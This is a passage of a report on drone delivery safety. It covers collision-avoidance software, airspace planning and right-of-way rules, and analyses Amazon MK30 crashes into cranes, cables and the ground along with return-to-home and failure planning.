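| Action | Chance of a near-collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1% | 100 |
| Turn right | 0.1% | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Climb | 0.3% | 30 + 30 = 60 |

The drone turns right. If the plane had been farther away, the chance of a near-collision might have been 0.1% if the drone carried on and 0.05% if it turned. The penalties would then have been 10 for carrying on and 25 for turning, so the drone would have carried on and checked again a moment later. This prevents it from swerving for every distant aircraft. Because sensors make errors, the software also has to weigh several positions where the other aircraft might be.

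Returning to the route after avoiding another aircraft is difficult, and Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* that industry standards cover the avoidance manoeuvre but not the return. Their team at Boeing simulated 122,416 arrangements of four aircraft crossing an area about 20 kilometres wide, all at the same height. With ACAS sXu, the aircraft used 20.7% more fuel than if each had flown its best route and ignored the others. In about 4% of the arrangements, at least two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

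Some aircraft got stuck repeatedly avoiding one another and turning back. With ACAS sXu, about one arrangement in 600 still had an aircraft short of its destination after 1,000 seconds. DAIDALUS, another avoidance program, used less extra fuel (9.7%) and rarely let aircraft come within 2,000 feet of one another, but about ten times as many of its arrangements ran out of time. The researchers warn against a strict comparison because the two programs have different settings and purposes. The simulation was also much more crowded than a typical meeting between one drone and one plane. Even so, operators should allow spare battery power for avoidance. If avoidance added 20% to a 12-minute delivery, the drone would need power for another 2.4 minutes.

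Most recent flight tests provide only indirect evidence about ACAS sXu on delivery drones. Sagetech's *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS X DAA* describes three rounds of tests with ACAS Xr, a related version designed for helicopters. Two ground radars and the radar model from the Canadian trials supplied ACAS Xr with useful tracks. Reliable Robotics also used ACAS Xr in a project on avoiding aircraft near an airport, which ended in September 2025. The company flew a Cessna 208B, a plane large enough to carry passengers.

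Avoidance software now fits on a small drone, but detecting aircraft without transponders still adds weight. In June 2026, Unmanned Systems Technology's *Autonomous Detect-and-Avoid Capabilities Demonstrated with Expanded Flight Tests* reported that Vigilant Aerospace had flown a system that runs ACAS X collision-avoidance algorithms on a single small computer. According to The Droning Company's *Vigilant Aerospace Demos Onboard Detect and Avoid with New FlightHorizon PILOT*, the light version receives transponder signals, and a heavier one adds radar to find aircraft that don't send them. FAA officials told the GAO that adapting ACAS for drone flights out of sight was at an early stage.

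### Keeping planned routes apart

Drones from different companies may fly over the same suburb at similar heights. They can't use ADS-B to avoid one another because the FAA generally bars them from transmitting it. Signals from so many drones could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft depend on.

Companies can instead separate their routes before takeoff through shared traffic services, known as *UAS traffic management* (UTM). Each company's software divides a planned flight into blocks of airspace, assigns a time window to each, and compares them with other companies' plans. If two overlap, the software for the later request changes the route or delays the launch. For example, if one drone has reserved a crossing point from 12:04:00 to 12:04:30 and another would reach it at 12:04:20, delaying the second launch by 15 seconds avoids the overlap.

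This method works only if drones follow their plans. *Conformance monitoring* checks that each drone stays within its reserved airspace and time, so other operators can react if it doesn't. Larger reservations allow for wind and delays but leave room for fewer drones. If each drone reserves a crossing point for 30 seconds, at most 120 can pass through it in an hour.

Companies already use such services around Dallas and Fort Worth, in a project with the FAA and NASA. According to the GAO, the companies agreed on a common standard for exchanging plans, and the FAA concluded that the industry could run many parts of the system itself. The FAA's Part 108 proposal also covers the companies that provide these services.

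Companies disagree about how much to rely on advance planning, rather than adjustments in the air, to keep aircraft apart. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* describes this disagreement between Wing and Robinson Helicopter. Advance planning makes flights predictable and avoids sudden manoeuvres. Adjusting in flight makes better use of the airspace and can handle an unexpected helicopter, but it requires reliable detection and communication throughout the flight.

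Drones may eventually avoid each other directly as well. Mosaic ATM's *Demonstration and Validation of RID DAA* describes six days of flight tests in Virginia using Remote ID, the identification signal that drones already broadcast. The project also recommended a smaller well-clear distance between drones. Remote ID's range is a weakness, because some transmitters that meet FAA standards reach only a fraction as far as others. ASTM has defined a way to measure the risk of collisions between drones but has not yet set limits for that risk.

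Shared planning does little to keep drones away from crewed aircraft. Pilots of small planes and helicopters don't normally send their routes to these services, and many change course as they fly.

### Who should give way

Small drones now yield to every other aircraft, but under the FAA's Part 108 proposal they would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless at least one of these applied:

- the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position by ADS-B or another approved device;
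- it was in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports;
- it was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- it was over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

Under the FAA's proposal, drones would need to be able to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Over an ordinary suburb outside controlled airspace, a delivery drone could rely on other aircraft to broadcast their positions. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B for all crewed flights below 500 feet but was concerned about the cost and burden. It instead proposed letting pilots choose between carrying a device that broadcasts their position and giving way to drones.

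Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* that AOPA and the airline pilots' union ALPA oppose the change. They argue that it would increase the danger to crewed aircraft, require too little detection equipment on drones and relax training for the people who oversee them. AOPA wants drones to avoid every aircraft.

The pilots' best argument is that they can't give way to a drone they can't see. A drone 1.5 metres wide reaches the NTSB's visibility threshold of 12 arc-minutes at about 430 metres. At a closing speed of 90 metres per second, the pilot would have less than five seconds to notice it, recognise the danger and turn. If the plane isn't broadcasting its position and the drone has no other sensor, neither is likely to avoid the other in time. Giving the drone priority wouldn't make a collision less likely, though it might settle who was at fault.

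Some pilots don't broadcast because their aircraft have no power supply for a standard transmitter. A general aviation group told the GAO that others fear the authorities could use the signal to track them or enforce noise rules.

Drone companies and their supporters reply that broadcasting its position is the most reliable way for an aircraft to be detected. Requiring every drone to detect aircraft that don't broadcast would mean adding expensive sensors with uncertain safety benefits, according to comments to the FAA. Some commenters considered mandatory broadcasting at low altitude the only workable solution. Many liked the idea of a cheap, portable device that could run in a glider or an old plane. Others said the drone industry should pay more of the cost because it is the newcomer.

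The measured ranges partly support the companies, since ADS-B gives much earlier warning than the cameras or radar in the Canadian trials. A small transmitter on a plane improves safety more than a mediocre sensor on a drone. But Transportation Department officials told the GAO that ADS-B alone was not a reliable way for drones to avoid other aircraft. When an advisory committee proposed a similar right-of-way rule in 2022, the FAA objected that the rule did not account for low-flying aircraft without transmitters or for police and military flights that switch theirs off.

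Portable devices also have limits. In government tests, the signal's strength depended on where the pilot mounted the device, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. A pilot might believe nearby drones could detect the plane when its structure was blocking the signal.

In its January 2026 notice, the FAA asked seven questions about these devices:

1. Do suitable alternatives to ADS-B already exist, and can they warn the user of a fault?
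2. What have authorities approved them for, what other benefits do they offer, and can they keep the user anonymous?
3. How quickly could manufacturers bring them to market once there is an approved standard?
4. Should they meet the same performance requirements as ADS-B?
5. Is an existing industry standard suitable?
6. What would be the drawbacks of requiring a fault indicator?
7. Could crewed aircraft make themselves detectable in some other way?

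A fault indicator would show a pilot that the device had stopped working, but it might not show that the plane was blocking a normal signal.

All seven questions are about equipment for crewed aircraft, and none are about better sensors for drones. This could mean the FAA was leaning towards wider broadcasting, which DroneXL says several aviation groups had requested. But the agency had already received many comments on drone sensors, so the questions are weak evidence of what the final rule will require.

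## Keeping clear of cranes, cables and the ground

A crane doesn't broadcast its position or move out of the way, so a delivery operator has to know about it before the flight or rely on the drone to detect it. Operators combine several methods, and each misses something:

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed map | Planning software keeps the route a set distance from recorded terrain, buildings, masts and power lines | Anything newer than the survey, and many thin cables |
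| Cameras or lidar on the drone | Software looks for objects near the flight path, then stops the drone or steers around them | Thin or faint objects, and anything outside the sensor's view |
| Check of the delivery spot | The drone examines the yard before it delivers | Cables above or beside the drone |
| Area scan by people | Staff look for new obstacles at set times | Anything that goes up between scans or stands too far away |

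*Lidar* measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses.

Maps are least reliable at the heights where delivery drones fly. Builders in the United States generally have to notify the FAA about structures taller than 200 feet (61 metres), including cranes, with stricter limits near airports. Amazon's drones cruise at 180 to 377 feet and Wing's at 150 to 300, so a crane short enough to go unreported can still block a route.

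### Why cables are harder to detect than cranes

Suppose a drone's camera has 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree field of view. A crane boom two metres wide spans ten pixels at about 245 metres, but a cable 1.5 centimetres thick spans only one pixel at 18 metres.

Amazon's MK30 cruises at 67 miles per hour, or 30 metres per second. If it could brake at 3 metres per second squared, it would need 150 metres to stop:

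stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 30² ÷ 6 = 150 metres

The drone could stop for the boom with about three seconds to spare, but it would reach the cable 0.6 seconds after the cable became one pixel wide in the camera image. Software can sometimes find a cable earlier, because a long line of faint pixels stands out better than a single one, but it can also mistake roof edges, branches and shadows for cables because they form lines too.

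The distance to a cable is also hard to judge. Two cameras side by side measure distance by comparing where an object appears in each picture. If a cable runs parallel to the line between the cameras, every part of it looks alike, so the software can't tell which points in the two pictures match.

Lidar measures distance directly, but its pulses can pass on either side of a cable. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres. Ignoring the width of the beams, each line of pulses that crosses the cable has about a 21% chance of hitting it. Ten lines would have a 91% chance of at least one hit:

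1 − (1 − 0.21)¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

One hit on a cable may not be enough to detect it, because software often discards isolated points as rain, dust or insects. Making the software more sensitive helps it find cables but also makes it react to more things that aren't obstacles.

In a customer's yard, the drone flies slowly enough to stop before it hits a cable. A drone climbing at two metres per second takes nine seconds to cover 18 metres. But it needs a sensor pointing at the cable to detect it, and a downward-facing camera used to check the lawn won't show a cable overhead.

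### Height errors and the December 2024 crashes

A drone also has to avoid the ground and detect when it has landed so that it can stop its motors. A barometer estimates height from air pressure, which falls by about one hectopascal for every 8 metres of climb near sea level. If the weather lowers the pressure by one hectopascal, the drone's estimate will be about 8 metres too high. A downward-pointing lidar measures height more precisely close to the ground, unless something else reflects its pulses first.

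On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones that Amazon was testing in Oregon crashed within minutes of each other. DroneDJ (2025) reported that each was over 200 feet up when its propellers stopped. The NTSB has completed its investigation, and a copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power.

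The evidence that rain contributed is weaker than the evidence that the software update did. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* summarises a Bloomberg report that the update had made the lidar more sensitive, that rain worsened its false readings, and that the software shut off the propellers because it registered a landing. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

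Earlier Amazon drones had "squat switches", metal prongs that confirmed contact with the ground, but Amazon had removed them from the MK30. Such a switch is useful because rain and dust don't cause false readings in it the way they can in a lidar. If the lidar wrongly indicates a landing once in 10,000 flights and an independent check fails once in 1,000, both would fail on only one flight in 10 million. The benefit is much smaller if the same software error can affect both.

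The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including some to the altitude-sensing systems, on 12 March 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), Amazon said it now used several sensor inputs so that a bad lidar reading could not cause an accident, but declined to explain how the systems work. Outsiders therefore can't judge how independent the inputs are. Amazon paused its commercial deliveries in January, citing a separate problem with dust and altitude sensors in Arizona, and resumed them in April.

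A supervisor could not have saved either drone, because an object falls 200 feet in about 3.5 seconds, which is too little time to notice the failure and restart the motors.

### Two drones and one crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s making commercial flights from Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same crane about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. The times below come from the NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025). The NTSB's accounts don't describe what the supervisor saw or did, so the last column is an inference.

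| Time | What happened | What a supervisor could have known or done |
|---|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a site 1.25 miles northeast of Amazon's delivery centre | Nothing, unless someone had told Amazon about the job |
| About 06:58 | An Amazon ground crew completes its morning rooftop scan and finds no obstruction | The supervisor had good reason to think the route was clear |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane | Someone near the site could have reported it, but the next scan was not due until about midday |
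| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs on a route planned at about 200 feet | The last scan was nearly three hours old |
| 09:49:03 | The drone's data stop about 150 feet west of the crane, and the crane operator feels an impact at about this time | If the live signal also stopped, the supervisor could have suspended launches and checked the last position |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs | The supervisor could still have kept it at the delivery centre |
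| 09:58:04 | The second drone begins to drop from about 200 feet | It was too late to help |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet east of the crane, with the drone at about 60 feet | The supervisor could stop further flights |

The flight data support the NTSB's time of about 09:58 for the second collision. The second drone left seven minutes and 22 seconds after the first one's data stopped, although a police officer described the drones as flying "back to back".

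The reported heights don't quite match. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet, but both drones recorded heights of about 200 feet shortly before their data ended. Even if they had stayed at 200 feet, they would have cleared the top by only about three feet. The second drone then lost 145 feet in four seconds, which looks more like a fall than a normal descent, although FLYING noted that it was unclear whether the drop began before the impact.

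#### Why the scan missed the crane

The crew scanned the area before the crane went up, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Amazon normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. A crane that goes up at a random moment between scans at 7 a.m. and noon stands for an average of two and a half hours before the next scan. Hourly scans would reduce that to 30 minutes. At Tolleson, a crew scanning every hour could have seen the crane by about 9 a.m., well before the first drone left.

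Scanning more often would not make distant cranes easier to see. A person could probably make out a boom two metres thick from 1.25 miles away, where it spans about 3.4 arc-minutes. At the edge of Amazon's 7.5-mile service area, the same boom would span less than 0.6 arc-minutes, which is too thin for the eye to resolve. An operator would need scans from other places, reports from builders or cameras spread across the area.

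#### Why the second drone took off

The first drone's crash gave Amazon new information about the route, if its staff recognised the crash in time. Amazon could have prevented the second collision with a simple rule that when a drone unexpectedly stops sending data, launches along its route are suspended until someone knows why.

The rule would cause some unnecessary delays. If one flight in 500 lost contact for a harmless reason, an operator making 6,000 deliveries a day would have 12 unnecessary holds a day across all its sites. Stopping launches on one route for ten minutes would do little harm compared with sending another drone into the same obstacle. Software could apply the hold without waiting for the supervisor to notice the lost contact.

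The crane operator knew something had hit the crane, and had stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone struck. A quick way to contact Amazon might have helped, but only if the message had reached the supervisor within about seven minutes.

#### What Amazon changed

Amazon planned to resume deliveries two days after the collisions, while the NTSB was still investigating. It said its internal review had found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology. It added what it called "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for moving obstructions such as cranes, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025).

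DroneXL argued that the new inspections amounted to an admission that the drone's own obstacle detection was unreliable. That is plausible, because the MK30 carries cameras and other sensors for avoiding obstacles. But Amazon may not have designed them to detect a crane at cruising speed. In that case, the drones could have worked as designed, and the route's safety would have depended on a scan with a gap of about five hours. The NTSB doesn't state in its accounts whether either drone detected the crane, so they don't settle the question.

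AOPA argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. The crashes showed a problem with the operation as a whole, because the first did not stop the next flight. They are weaker evidence of how often the sensors fail, because both drones were the same model and flew much the same route, so whatever caused the first to fail to detect the crane would probably affect the second too.

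The NTSB has published its factual findings on the first collision, but its record includes no probable cause. NTSB Reports, an independent index of the board's investigations, lists the record as a factual report.

### Cable strikes in Waco and Huntington Woods

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 hit an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. The cable damaged its propellers, and the drone made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which it searches for a clear spot and lands there. Amazon reported the incident to the FAA and paid for the cable's repair. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB decided that the incident did not meet its threshold for an investigation, so it will not issue a finding on the cause.

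A more damaging crash followed on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. An MK30 had just delivered a bottle of shampoo to Jim Brennan's backyard when it struck a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and hit a neighbour's garage, damaging the roof. Brennan had seen the danger. "All of a sudden I realized it's under a wire," he said. *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) reports his account and Amazon's statement that nobody was hurt.

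The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* reports that the drone also touched power lines, and that the utility DTE briefly cut electricity to a nearby home to remove it. CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home* reports DTE's statement that the drone caught in an electric line before crashing. Both accounts can be true if the drone hit the fibre-optic cable first. The FAA and NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*, but neither has published a cause.

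Both drones descended without trouble and hit the cables on the way back up. A drone that climbs along exactly the path it descended shouldn't hit a stationary cable, so the drones may have moved sideways before or during the climb, or the cables may have moved in the wind. Either drone could also have narrowly missed the cable on the way down. A shift of one or two metres could be enough to cause a collision, and satellite positioning alone can be off by more than that.

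An operator could reduce this risk by allowing deliveries only where a wide column of air is clear from the delivery height up to the cruising height. The column has to allow for the drone's width, its position error and any sway in nearby cables. If a drone measures 1 metre from centre to tip and can be 3 metres off its planned path, and a nearby cable can sway 0.5 metres, the planned path has to stay at least 4.5 metres from the cable. Many small yards might not have enough room.

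The risk of hitting cables also depends on delivery height. Amazon's drone drops packages from 13 feet, which can put it below the cables running to a house. Wing's drone hovers at 23 feet, above some of these cables, but it can still hit higher ones. Zipline's aircraft stays at 330 feet, far above household cables, but the droid it lowers and the line holding it still have to avoid them.

### Accident rates and other operators

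After the crash in Huntington Woods, Michigan, Amazon told reporters that it made nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. That is about 180,000 in 30 days. If this was the only crash in that period, Amazon would have had about one crash per 180,000 deliveries.

This estimate is very uncertain. At the 95% confidence level, a single crash in 180,000 deliveries is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 32,000 and one in 7 million. Choosing a month because it contains a crash also makes the rate look worse than it may be over a longer period, but minor crashes may never reach the news.

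At 12 minutes per delivery, the same estimate works out to one crash per 36,000 flight hours. Under the European risk method, the medicine service described earlier is expected to lose control no more than about once in 10,000 hours. Amazon's estimated crash rate is lower, but this is only a rough comparison because a drone can lose control without crashing, and can crash into a crane while under control.

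Amazon would need months to show that a fix had worked. To show with 95% confidence that it had halved the crash rate to one in 360,000 deliveries, it would need about 1.08 million deliveries without a crash, by the same calculation as for the reliability test of a new drone. That would take about 180 days at 6,000 deliveries a day.

There is no good way to calculate a rate for the 2025 incidents because, when FLYING reported on the Waco strike, Amazon had not updated its delivery total since passing 100 deliveries in 2023. A delivery rate should also exclude the December 2024 test crashes and a collision during a February 2025 test flight, which is covered in the NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025).

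Other companies' drones have crashed too. In September 2022, a Wing drone came down on power lines near Brisbane, Australia, and about 2,000 customers lost electricity. Swiss Post suspended its drone flights in 2019 after two Matternet drones crashed in Zurich, one into the lake and the other near a group of young children.

These cases show that Amazon isn't the only company with crashes, but they don't show which company is safest. Wing and Zipline had made more than 2 million deliveries worldwide between them by late 2025, according to FLYING. A comparison would also need a complete count of each company's crashes, based on the same definition of a crash. Even then, a Zipline aircraft that parachutes supplies to a rural African clinic faces different hazards from an MK30 descending into a suburban yard.

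NTSB investigations can't provide that count because the board doesn't investigate every incident. The reports Part 108 would require could help because they would include landings like the one in Waco even if no one was hurt.

### Would more human watching have prevented these crashes?

Amazon's response to the Tolleson collisions suggests that people needed to watch more closely. The December 2024 crashes suggest the opposite, that the weak point was equipment no remote supervisor could have corrected in time. The answer depends on where the person is and what they are watching:

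| Crash | State of the findings | Could a remote supervisor have prevented it? | Could someone nearby have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, December 2024 | Final, with a probable cause | No | No |
| Tolleson, first drone | Factual findings, no probable cause | Unlikely without a report of the crane | Yes, by reporting it before takeoff |
| Tolleson, second drone | Factual findings, no probable cause | Probably, by suspending launches | Yes |
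| Waco, November 2025 | FAA investigation; no NTSB investigation | Unlikely | Perhaps, by rejecting the delivery spot |
| Huntington Woods, November 2026 | FAA and NTSB investigations open | Unlikely | Perhaps, by rejecting the delivery spot |

Live video would not have given a supervisor much time to save the first Tolleson drone. A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 180 metres in the six seconds a person might take to notice an obstacle and send a command. If the drone needs another five seconds to avoid the crane, the person has to start reacting when the crane is 330 metres away. They would also have to be watching that drone's video at the right moment.

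The crane stood in plain view for nearly two hours before the first collision. Someone near the building site could have reported it without watching any drones, a much easier task than following each flight. One report would have protected every flight on the route that morning.

A person in the yard would also be more useful before the drone descends than while it climbs. A drone climbing from 13 feet at two metres per second would reach a cable at 20 feet in about one second. Brennan saw the wire, but even an observer with a stop button might not have reacted in time. Someone who inspected the yard before the first delivery could have rejected the spot or chosen another. The operator would need to repeat the inspection when cables change, but not for every package.

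The second Tolleson collision is therefore the strongest case for better remote supervision. A supervisor who knew that the previous drone had disappeared on the same route would have had enough reason to keep the next one at the delivery centre, without needing to see the crane or steer a drone around it.

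## Planning for a lost link or a failed system

When a drone's control link fails, its supervisor can keep other drones on the ground and warn people nearby, but the drone has to finish the flight by following instructions the operator stored on board before takeoff.

Sometimes only one direction of the link fails. If commands stop getting through, the supervisor may see the drone flying towards a storm but be unable to recall it. If the drone's reports stop arriving, the supervisor can still send commands but won't know where the drone is. The drone still receives everything the ground sends, so it won't detect that fault unless the ground station normally acknowledges its reports.

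Two minutes after its last report, a drone flying at 20 metres per second could be anywhere within 2.4 kilometres, an area of about 18 square kilometres. If the drone always follows the same route home, the supervisor can narrow its position to a short stretch of that route, hold launches that would cross it and telephone a nearby heliport. Reaching a pilot already in the air is harder. Ryan notes that the GAO found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

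### Return-to-home, step by step

*Return-to-home* is a built-in routine that flies the drone back to a set point when the link fails, the battery runs low or a person commands it. After a lost link, it typically works like this:

1. **Trigger.** The ground station sends a short signal at regular intervals, perhaps once a second. The routine starts when several in a row fail to arrive.
2. **Wait.** The drone hovers, circles or carries on for a set time in case the link recovers.
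3. **Climb.** It rises to a preset height, unless it is already higher.
4. **Fly back.** It heads straight for the home point or follows a planned route.
5. **Check the battery.** All the way back, software compares the energy left with the energy needed, and picks a closer landing place if the drone won't make it.
6. **Land.** The drone descends over the home point, lands and stops its motors.

The operator also has to decide what the drone should do if the link recovers on the way home. Continuing home is usually simpler, because a drone that keeps changing direction in patchy coverage could use up its battery.

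How long a drone should wait for the link to return before abandoning a delivery is a compromise. If, for example, 20 in every 1,000 flights lose the link for more than 5 seconds but only one loses it for more than 30, a 5-second wait would cause 20 abandoned deliveries and a 30-second wait only one. But a drone that carries on at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres in 30 seconds, perhaps deeper into an area without coverage. Hovering avoids this, but a winged drone can use several times as much power hovering as cruising.

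Many drones measure the return height from the launch point instead of the ground below. If a 45-metre mast stands on a hill 50 metres above the launch point, a drone set to return at 90 metres would hit the mast five metres below its top. Raising the return height for the whole area brings the drone closer to crewed aircraft, so a planner in hilly country may need a different height for each part of the route. A map won't show a crane that went up that morning, and the drone's sensors may miss it.

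The start of a climb can also be dangerous. If the link fails while the drone is hovering beside a cable in a customer's yard, it should climb along the same vertical path it came down. If its package is hanging on a line, the drone needs to reel the line in or release it before flying away.

The home point can be out of date or wrong. A crew that launches from a van and then drives off has to update it, or the drone will land where the van used to be. If the drone records the point before its satellite receiver has a good fix, a 30-metre error could make it land in the traffic lane of a car park. A fixed hub avoids both problems as long as the planner enters the right coordinates. It also needs a spare pad for unexpected returns, because another drone may be on the main one.

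A drone with poor satellite reception may be unable to fly home. With the sensor error used in the earlier navigation example, a position calculated from inertial sensors alone would be wrong by 4 kilometres after 400 seconds. The drone needs another way to find its position, such as a camera, or it needs to land nearby. Planners can't assume that satellite signals will still work when the link fails, since a jammer could block both.

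### How a headwind changes the battery reserve

Suppose a drone is 8 kilometres from its hub and has an airspeed of 20 metres per second. It needs 400 seconds to return in still air. A 10-metre-per-second headwind halves its ground speed, so the return takes 800 seconds.

If a full battery lasts for 1,200 seconds of cruising, and hovering uses no extra power, the reserve depends on the wind as follows:

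| Wind | Time out | Time back | Battery time left at landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still air both ways | 400 s | 400 s | 400 s |
| 10 m/s tailwind out, headwind back | 267 s | 800 s | 133 s |
| Still air out, 10 m/s headwind back | 400 s | 800 s | 0 s |

A tailwind on the way out saves 133 seconds, which is less than the 400 seconds the headwind adds on the way back.

The *point of no return* is the greatest distance from which the drone can still get home with its reserve intact. If the operator wants to keep 200 seconds in reserve, 1,000 seconds are available for the round trip:

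distance = available time × (speed out × speed back) ÷ (speed out + speed back)

The speeds are ground speeds. The point of no return is 10 kilometres away in still air, 7.5 kilometres with a tailwind out and a headwind back, and about 6.7 kilometres if the headwind starts just as the drone turns back. A house 8 kilometres away is therefore within range on a calm day but beyond the point of no return in both windy cases.

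A fixed battery warning doesn't account for this. If the drone turns back when 30% of its charge remains, it has 360 seconds of flight left, which isn't enough to get home from 8 kilometres even in still air. The software needs to keep recalculating the energy needed to get home, using the distance and the measured wind. It also has to allow for ageing, because a battery that has lost a fifth of its capacity would last 960 seconds and leave only 160 in reserve after a round trip in still air.

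The return height also affects battery use, because wind is usually stronger higher up. By a common rule of thumb for open ground, a wind of 10 metres per second at a height of 60 metres would be about 11 metres per second at 120 metres. The trip home at the greater height would take 889 seconds instead of 800, and the climb would use additional energy.

Flying faster may help. At 25 metres per second through the air, the drone would get home against the original headwind in 533 seconds. That saves energy only if flying at that speed takes less than one and a half times as much power.

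### When flying home is the wrong response

A lost link doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the aircraft, and a drone with a failing motor may have a perfect link. The stored plan therefore has to depend on whether the drone can still control its flight, find its position and reach a landing place:

| Response | When it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the route | Only the link has failed, and the drone is nearly home or will soon regain coverage | The drone reaches a yard that nobody can check |
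| Hold | The outage is likely to be short and the battery is nearly full | The drone uses energy without getting closer to a landing place |
| Fly home | The drone is healthy and has enough energy for the wind | It meets an obstacle or a stronger headwind |
| Divert to a prepared site | Home is too far but the site is within reach | Someone is using the site |
| Land at once | A motor, the battery or the position estimate is failing | There are people, traffic or water below |
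| Open a parachute | The drone can no longer control its flight and is high enough | It drifts, and nobody can choose where it lands |

Diverting can save a lot of energy in wind. The drone in the battery example needs 800 seconds to get home against the headwind, but could reach a site 2 kilometres downwind in 67 seconds. The operator has to keep checking that its landing sites are usable, since a church car park that is empty on weekdays may be full on Sunday.

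A drone that must land at once can still choose its landing spot. In a safe contingent landing, the routine that followed the cable strike in Waco, the MK30 switches from forward to vertical flight and then looks for a clear spot. According to FLYING, the routine can be triggered by unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic or several simultaneous system failures. After the landing, a recovery team collects the drone and takes it back for inspection. Amazon tests the routine by simulating failures along with complications such as fog or a blocked landing area.

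A parachute greatly reduces the force of a crash but leaves no control over where the drone lands. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that falls from 60 metres hits the ground at about 34 metres per second. Under a parachute that slows it to 5 metres per second, it hits with about 2% as much energy. The descent takes 12 seconds, during which a 10-metre-per-second wind carries the drone 120 metres, perhaps from an empty field onto a road. A parachute also needs height to open, so it is little use when the drone is hovering a few metres above a yard.

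### Staying in control after a motor or battery fails

All these responses except the parachute need a drone that can still steer. Under the FAA's Part 108 proposal, automated systems should keep the aircraft stable even after an equipment failure, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. The proposal would not allow the failure of a single part to disable the whole power system, and it would require the drone to stay under control after a propulsion failure.

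Crenshaw (2025), in *Comments BVLOS DOT Letter*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that these requirements appear to rule out quadcopters, which have four rotors. If one rotor stops, the drone tips towards it unless the opposite rotor also slows almost to a stop. The remaining two then carry twice their usual load, and because both turn in the same direction, the drone starts to spin. A drone with six rotors in a ring can balance on four, each carrying one and a half times its usual load, if the motors are powerful enough.

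Crenshaw is mainly concerned with inspection drones that weigh about five pounds. He argues that the FAA shouldn't apply the same design rules to them as to a 1,300-pound aircraft, and that small drones already flying safely under waivers should remain eligible. His argument is strong for a light quadcopter over a fenced-off substation, but weaker for a heavy delivery drone that crosses hundreds of gardens a day.

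Drones with spare rotors still need testing. Amazon's MK30 has six propellers, and in September 2024 two Amazon drones collided at the company's range in Pendleton, Oregon, during tests of how they respond to engine failure.

### Two protective routines in one test flight

Another test at Pendleton, on 21 February 2025, ended in a crash after the drone avoided one hazard and hit another. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, Amazon was testing the MK30's safe contingent landing during the climb after a delivery. Staff had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area, and as the MK30 hovered there, an employee flew another drone above it.

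The MK30 detected the other drone and descended. It struck the cart and came to rest beside it, then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed. Nobody was hurt, but the drone had substantial damage to its upper wing struts and fuselage. The weather was clear, with a wind of only 6 knots (3 metres per second).

The NTSB said the probable cause was the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident. The NTSB's findings also list the pilot's control of the aircraft, but its account mentions no command from the pilot.

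Descending was a sensible way to avoid the aircraft above, but it took the drone towards the cart below. The drone needed a manoeuvre that avoided both, such as moving sideways before descending. If no such manoeuvre existed, the software needed a rule for choosing the less harmful collision. Always putting aircraft avoidance first might make sense if a helicopter is approaching, but not if the aircraft above is a small drone and the obstacle below is a child.

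The NTSB doesn't explain why the drone took off again. The software may have resumed the climb it would normally make after a delivery, or the impact may have affected a sensor. In either case, a rule that keeps the motors off after an emergency landing until someone inspects the drone would prevent a second takeoff.

But such a rule would be dangerous after a false landing signal like the ones in December 2024, because the drone could not restart its motors in the air. The software should therefore lock the motors only when independent evidence, such as a signal from a squat switch, confirms that the drone has landed.

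Testing each protective routine separately won't reveal these conflicts. A drone with seven routines, one each for a lost link, a low battery, a nearby aircraft, an obstacle, a geofence, a motor failure and a poor position estimate, has 21 pairs of routines. Testing each pair in five phases of flight would take 105 scenarios, even before varying the wind or the order of events. Simulation can cover most of them, and flight tests can cover those where a mistake would do the most harm.

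### Link coverage and the dispute over unlicensed radio

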